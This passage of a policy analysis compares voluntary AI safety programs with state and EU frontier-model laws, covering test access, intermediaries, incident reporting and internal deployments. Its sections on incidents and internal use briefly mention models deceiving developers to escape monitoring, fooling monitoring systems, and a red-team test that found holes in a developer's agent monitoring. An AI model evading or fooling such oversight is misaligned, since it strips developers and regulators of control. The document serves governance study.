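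Outsiders can examine open-weight models most thoroughly, because they can run the model on their own computers, change it and repeat a test as often as they like. With a closed model, they can only send requests and read the answers, and the developer can update the model between tests or close their account. Government testers often receive a version without safeguards, but the developer has no obligation to give other testers the same access.

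Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's consent. A developer may use one internally for months. The breach of Hugging Face began with a model that OpenAI had not yet released. Tests after release also come too late to prevent some harm, particularly from open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall.

Testing without consent works best on companies that release their models openly. It would draw attention to DeepSeek and Alibaba, but it would reveal nothing about a more capable model that another developer keeps internal.

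### Reaching deployers through other companies

No agency could negotiate with every company that uses AI, but many deployers depend on a few larger businesses that could set safety conditions for their customers. The regulation of American stockbrokers is a rough precedent. Thomas explains that an industry body regulates the brokers, who take part in virtually every trade, so the body's rules apply to at least one side of nearly all trades.

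Several kinds of company stand between developers and the public:

| Company | What it could require | Who could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Monitoring and an emergency contact for high-risk uses | Deployers that run models on their own machines |
| Model repository | Safety documents before it lists or promotes a model | Users who get a copy elsewhere |
| App store | The name of the underlying model and tests of the finished product | Makers of web services and internal tools |
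| Insurer | Basic controls as a condition of coverage | Deployers that go without insurance |
| Large customer | Evidence of testing from its suppliers | Suppliers that sell only to consumers or small firms |

Requirements set by a cloud host or app store would be voluntary for the host or store but not for a deployer that needs its services. They are therefore more likely than an open invitation to reach careless deployers, which would rarely volunteer for a safety program but may well want to sell through an app store.

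The best evidence that such pressure works comes from cybersecurity insurance. According to Thomas, insurers failed for decades to make their customers more secure but have succeeded in the past several years by enforcing the terms of their policies, mainly by getting companies to adopt familiar measures such as two-factor authentication and prompt software updates. Thomas takes this as a reason to doubt that insurers can manage frontier AI, where the best precautions are still unclear. The cybersecurity record is more encouraging for deployers, because many of them do not monitor the AI systems they run, and an insurer can require monitoring without understanding how a model works.

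The most dangerous deployers may still avoid every intermediary. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards, for example, will not look for one in an app store. Suppose cloud hosts serve 800 of 1,000 deployers, and the other 200 run open-weight models on their own machines and are three times as hazardous on average. The hosts' conditions would cover 80% of deployers but only 57% of the total hazard. If strict conditions drove another 100 deployers as hazardous as those 200 off the cloud, the conditions would cover even less of the hazard.

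Intermediaries also have their own interests. A cloud host earns money from the customers it would have to turn away, and it would lose them to a competitor if it acted alone. A host that also develops models could write conditions that favor its own models. A host can more easily see how much computing a customer buys than how the customer uses it, so it would have to rely on what the customer reports or intrude on private data.

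Large customers have fewer of these conflicts, because they would suffer from a supplier's failure themselves. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool can ask for tests in the setting where its doctors will use it. Singapore's assurance pilot showed that specialist firms can carry out such tests. If hospitals asked for the same evidence, a supplier could pay for one set of tests and show the results to all of them. This would lower the cost for small suppliers and leave fewer excuses for having no evidence.

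## What would mandates reach that voluntary programs miss?

A hospital that asks for safety tests can influence only the suppliers that want its business, but a legislature can require tests from companies that would rather not provide them. Two American rules, one on food labels and one on restaurant inspections, let economists observe what changed when disclosure became mandatory.

### Salad dressings without labels

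American food companies could choose whether to print nutrition facts on their products until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made labels compulsory for most foods. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) studied salad dressings using supermarket sales data from before and after the change.

Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones did not. Unraveling had begun but stopped partway. The unlabeled dressings still varied widely in fat, and shoppers could not tell a moderately fatty one from a very fatty one. When labels became compulsory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly, so shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about them. Unraveling should have been easier for dressings than it would be for AI safety tests, because the labels were cheap and credible.

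The same law worked less well for cooking oil. It barred health claims for any food above a certain fat content, which ruled out every cooking oil, although some oils are better for the heart than others. In *The Importance of Nutrition Labeling and Health Claim Regulation on Product Choice*, Mathios used sales data from 20 supermarkets in New York State and found that shoppers then moved toward oils higher in saturated fat. Nearly all the oils already had nutrition labels, so the law gave shoppers little new information and removed a useful comparison. A rigid format for AI risk reports could do similar damage if it stopped developers from publishing something more informative.

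### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a grade card after each hygiene inspection. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Some cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card, while others let restaurants choose for some months. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), used this difference to compare mandatory and voluntary disclosure at 13,544 restaurants.

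| | Display compulsory | Display voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Average inspection score | Up 4.40 points | Up 3.25 points |
| Revenue of restaurants with an A | Up 5.7% | Up 3.3% |
| Revenue of restaurants with a C | Down 1% | No clear difference from those with an A |

Voluntary display produced about three-quarters of the improvement in scores. But most cities made display compulsory within the year, and restaurants may have cleaned up because they expected this. Jin and Leslie therefore do not treat the result as strong evidence for or against unraveling.

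Judging by revenue, customers seem to have spent less at restaurants with poor hygiene only where restaurants had to disclose it. News reports had emphasized the compulsory rule, so customers in places where disclosure was voluntary may not have realized that a restaurant without a hygiene card had chosen not to post one.

The study also reported that grading cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, and officials elsewhere often cited this result when they adopted similar grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the evidence did not support it. Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak before grading began, and illness was already falling as the outbreak faded. Applying the original method to nearby counties that had not introduced grades produced the same apparent effect.

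In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) wrote that illness in Los Angeles still fell relative to central and northern California, though the decline was not significant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that grading may have led restaurants in neighboring counties to improve too.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but their criticism affects how to interpret the scores. The original study had used the fall in illness to argue that restaurants were cleaner and that inspectors had not just become more generous. Without that evidence, lenient inspectors could account for part of the improvement in scores. AI evaluators might also feel pressure to be lenient if a bad result could delay a product worth billions of dollars.

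Every city required inspections, and only displaying the result was ever voluntary. In most AI programs the test itself is optional, so the modest gap between the two columns probably understates how much mandates could add.

### Three laws for AI developers

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, as the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. That version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The third law is the EU's AI Act, and following the voluntary Code described earlier is one way to comply with it.

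| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| Training that brings a model under the main safety rules | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Yearly revenue at which the full duties apply | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum |
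| Does the law require safety tests? | Only those in the developer's own framework | Only those in the developer's own framework | Yes |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two state laws are similar because New York rewrote its Act to match California's. They now have the same computing threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and the same revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

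The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. In the framework, the developer must explain how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When it releases a model, the developer must summarize its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish its reasons within 30 days. This rule would make it harder to weaken commitments without a clear justification, as Google DeepMind and xAI both did with voluntary ones.

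However, the developer still chooses its own tests and danger thresholds. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Article 55 of the EU's AI Act goes further than SB 53 by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find.

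Fines under the state laws are small for the companies they cover, so they would matter mostly for the publicity. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the state originally planned. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of $600 million in the EU, 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

The state laws may not last in their present form either. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court ruling or an act of Congress could override one.

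### Incidents that nobody has to report

New York's 72-hour incident reporting rule mostly covers events that involve actual harm, such as a stolen or uncontrolled model causing injury or death. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California also limited some reporting categories to incidents that cause harm, according to an analysis by its legislature.

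Reporting many near misses would therefore remain voluntary. If a model broke into another company's computers but injured nobody, the incident might fall outside New York's definition, even though regulators could learn a lot from it.

The deadline starts only when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer that barely monitors its models will learn of fewer incidents. The state office that receives the reports must consider passing them to the attorney general, who can seek fines. Looking hard for incidents therefore increases a developer's legal risk. The law needs some check on whether developers are looking, such as inspections or minimum standards for monitoring.

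The reports also will not create an AI version of the Toxics Release Inventory. New York will publish anonymized totals from 2028, but the reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law, so outside researchers cannot use them to compare companies inside and outside voluntary programs unless the state gives them confidential access. The state could also make the comparison itself.

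### How voluntary review came to resemble licensing

The federal government has no statute like SB 53 or the RAISE Act. When the Trump administration was considering a review system for frontier models in May 2026, Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that the president probably lacked the authority to make it compulsory. The best candidate was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing supplies needed for national defense. President Biden had used it in 2023 to require AI testing, but Ball and Frazier thought that compelled access to a model did not clearly fall under any of its powers. They proposed a voluntary period of two or three weeks for government testing before each release.

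President Trump's order of June 2 kept the review voluntary. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described the result as licensing in practice.

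No statute required developers to get a license before selling a model, but the government had shown that it could take a model off the market. A developer that declined to share its next model would have to wonder whether an export order would follow. This pressure can bring in American companies that would not join for a badge.

This kind of pressure has drawbacks that an ordinary licensing law could avoid. A statute would normally state what a developer must show and how it can appeal, whereas the administration has not published its framework. The export order also applied to a company that had accepted government testing since 2024, so joining early did not protect it. If developers conclude that they could lose a product by showing officials a dangerous ability, they have a reason to show less or to avoid the tests that would reveal it.

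### Anthropic's bill and the charge of capture

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

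Anthropic had circulated a more limited draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a license, and the law would override some state rules. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

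The critics have a strong case against the test for blocking a model, because an agency may have good evidence that a model is dangerous without being able to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. The lack of licenses for evaluators is also a weakness if developers choose and pay them, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors before the reform. Even if every covered developer had to be audited, lenient auditors would reveal little about them.

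Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is when companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. METR's evaluators already work inside Anthropic, so a law requiring such access would burden Anthropic less than it would a competitor starting from nothing.

But a careful company would support the same law for better reasons. Good sellers in Akerlof's market also gain when someone identifies the lemons, and so do their customers. Anthropic's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence about whether the rule is good. It is more useful to ask which companies would pay for it and whether it would reduce risk. A threshold of $500 million in revenue would put most of the cost on large companies, so it is harder to argue that the rule is meant to keep out start-ups. That argument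 would be stronger against a law that required every developer to run the same expensive tests.

### Developers below the thresholds

A mandate removes developers' choice about joining, but a threshold that exempts small companies can still leave out the most hazardous ones. In the earlier example, five developers had hazards of 1 to 5. Suppose a law covers only the three largest. If they are also the three most hazardous, the law covers 12 of the 15 units of hazard. If they are the three safest, it covers only 6, the same as the voluntary program that attracted the safest three.

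New York counts an affiliate's revenue toward the $500 million threshold, so a large company cannot avoid the full duties by moving its AI work to a small subsidiary. But a start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a very capable model and earn almost no revenue. It would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model at release, but not its risk assessments. The Act's fines for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers, so the start-up could neglect even these duties without facing those fines.

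The computing threshold has a similar weakness. New York counts later fine-tuning toward the total, which stops developers from splitting one large training run into smaller parts to stay under the threshold, but a developer may still be able to add a dangerous ability with very little extra computing.

An efficient developer can also stay far below the limit. DeepSeek reported in its V3 technical report that the model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. The DeepSeek models that CAISI found easy to jailbreak in 2025 were built on V3. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, while the state laws have a fixed cutoff.

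### Foreign open-weight models

On paper, New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It could therefore apply to a Chinese open-weight model running on a server in Manhattan, if the model and its developer were large enough.

A developer with no staff, property or customers in New York could ignore the attorney general's attempts to collect a fine. Even a developer that agreed to withdraw its model could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded. Regulators would have more power over the American cloud hosts and repositories that distribute the model, but these laws do not make those companies responsible for checking it.

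Voluntary programs have not reached most of these developers either. Testing a foreign model without the developer's consent at least gives users and defenders information about it, and it does not require a court to have jurisdiction over the developer.

### Models used only inside a company

A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Most voluntary programs let the developer decide whether outsiders learn about such a model, but the state laws limit that choice. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In New York, their frameworks must also cover the risk that an internal model gets around human oversight.

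The laws let developers decide most of what these summaries contain. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose. A company that assesses its internal models superficially could submit a short, reassuring summary every quarter. In New York, a developer must publish a report only when it makes a model available to someone outside the company for purposes other than developing or evaluating it, so the public may learn nothing about a model used only internally.

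Charnock and colleagues propose asking more specifically how long internal models work without a person directing them, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has checked if a model can fool the systems that monitor it. The answers would let a regulator compare developers and notice when one begins to rely much more heavily on unsupervised AI.

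Outside checks would still matter even if companies reported honestly, because a company may not know how weak its controls are. In one case, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A quarterly summary written before that test would have left them out.

Publishing all the answers could do harm. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might do the same, much as Ding's model predicts for safety warnings. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest giving regulators the details and the public a general summary.

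California also protects employees who warn the attorney general or federal authorities about a serious danger. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An employee may be the only person willing to tell a regulator about a hazard that management would rather not disclose.

### Deployers and existing law

JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that the RAISE Act imposes duties on frontier developers and does not regulate deployers as a separate class. SB 53 also focuses on developers. A small company that gives an AI agent access to its customers' bank accounts would have no duty under either law to test the agent.

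Other laws apply to deployers, but they address particular uses and harms. Colorado's 2024 law on "high-risk" AI systems focuses on discrimination. In early 2026, the law firm Alston & Bird wrote that it was scheduled to take effect that June. As passed, the law excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from duties such as writing a risk management policy.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to monitor those systems and assign people to oversee them. Most of these duties were originally to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by more than a year.

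Older laws also apply when a company uses AI. An American bank may not discriminate in lending, whether the decision comes from an employee or a model, and a hospital can be liable if its software injures a patient. These laws cover small companies, but they are mostly enforced after the harm has happened. They do little to deter a business that does not understand the risk or could not pay the damages.

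A legislature could require safety tests for particular uses of AI, such as medical advice or control of industrial equipment, though it is unlikely to require every business that uses a chatbot to commission them. Because the duty would depend on how the system could harm people, it would also apply to a small deployer with a dangerous product.

### Where voluntary programs fit

Voluntary programs can be useful where these laws have gaps. Inaraja Vera, in *Voluntary Regulation* (2025), argues that governments should consider such programs when a binding rule cannot pass, when officials lack the information to enforce one, or when a rule would face serious legal obstacles. All three conditions occur in AI. Congress has passed no law requiring safety tests of frontier models, regulators have no list of deployers, and the president's power to compel tests is doubtful.

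His examples come mainly from environmental law. State agencies often do not know where small contaminated sites are, so an owner who volunteers for a cleanup program may reveal a site that inspectors might never have found. The program can be useful even if the owner already planned to clean the site, because officials can check the work. Government testers could likewise improve a test that a developer already planned to run.

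Some of these programs also change behavior more than 33/50 clearly did. The US government, for example, pays farmers to adopt practices that protect soil and water. Inaraja Vera cites research estimating what share of the farms using each practice would not have done so without the program. The estimated share was about 80% for structural measures, such as permanent strips of vegetation, and 88% for plans to manage fertilizer and manure, but only 56% for methods that disturb the soil less.

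These programs pay for costly work, whereas an AI pledge often gives companies credit for work they already do. A government could likewise pay for tests at small deployers that would otherwise run none. This would cost public money, and critics object to paying businesses not to cause harm.

Voluntary programs can also cover what a new law leaves out. American rules on diesel engines applied to new vehicles, so Congress funded voluntary grants to clean up older ones. AI laws could similarly leave out older models and developers just below a threshold.

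Inaraja Vera also argues that the prospect of a mandate can discourage people from volunteering. Landowners may avoid a conservation program if they fear the agency will use what it learns about their property to impose restrictions later. In Segerson and Miceli's model, by contrast, a stronger threat of a mandate brings more cooperation.

Both can be right, because the threat's effect depends on what firms expect to happen if they join or stay out. A company has a reason to join if its cooperation might prevent a law or if holdouts will face stricter treatment, but a reason to stay out if the data it volunteers will be used against it. EPA gave companies a reason to stay out when it used its nanomaterials program to identify firms that had failed to file required notices. The narrower safe harbor described earlier could reduce this fear.

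### Do voluntary programs keep laws away?

Critics worry that voluntary programs make a problem look solved and so reduce the pressure to pass a law. Ball and Frazier present that reduced pressure as an advantage, telling developers that accepting voluntary tests is their best chance of avoiding compulsory ones. Minnesota made a similar bargain explicit when it promised farmers an exemption from future rules if they joined a water pollution program.

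Inaraja Vera replies that binding rules often follow voluntary programs. For example, EPA started a voluntary program on refrigerants in 2007, and a ban on some refrigerants followed in 2010. EPA also regulated PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, years after starting a voluntary program for some of them. A program can weaken opposition to a later law by developing new technology or making a practice normal.

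These cases show that voluntary programs do not always prevent legislation, but they cannot show whether the laws would have come sooner or been stricter without the programs. A delay of several years matters more for AI than for most industries because developers may release several generations of models in that time.

New York's law gives some support to both sides. Its findings state that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them were providing "consistent and sufficient" information. Legislators could copy the voluntary frameworks, and the frameworks' uneven quality was a reason to act. But the law largely requires companies to follow frameworks they write themselves. Without the voluntary frameworks to copy, legislators might have required specific tests or passed nothing.

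A legislature can limit the delay by passing a fallback rule when the voluntary program starts. For example, the law could require outside tests of every frontier model after 18 months unless all developers above a stated threshold have already accepted them. EPA had no such fallback when it launched its nanomaterials program, and its reporting rule came nine years later.
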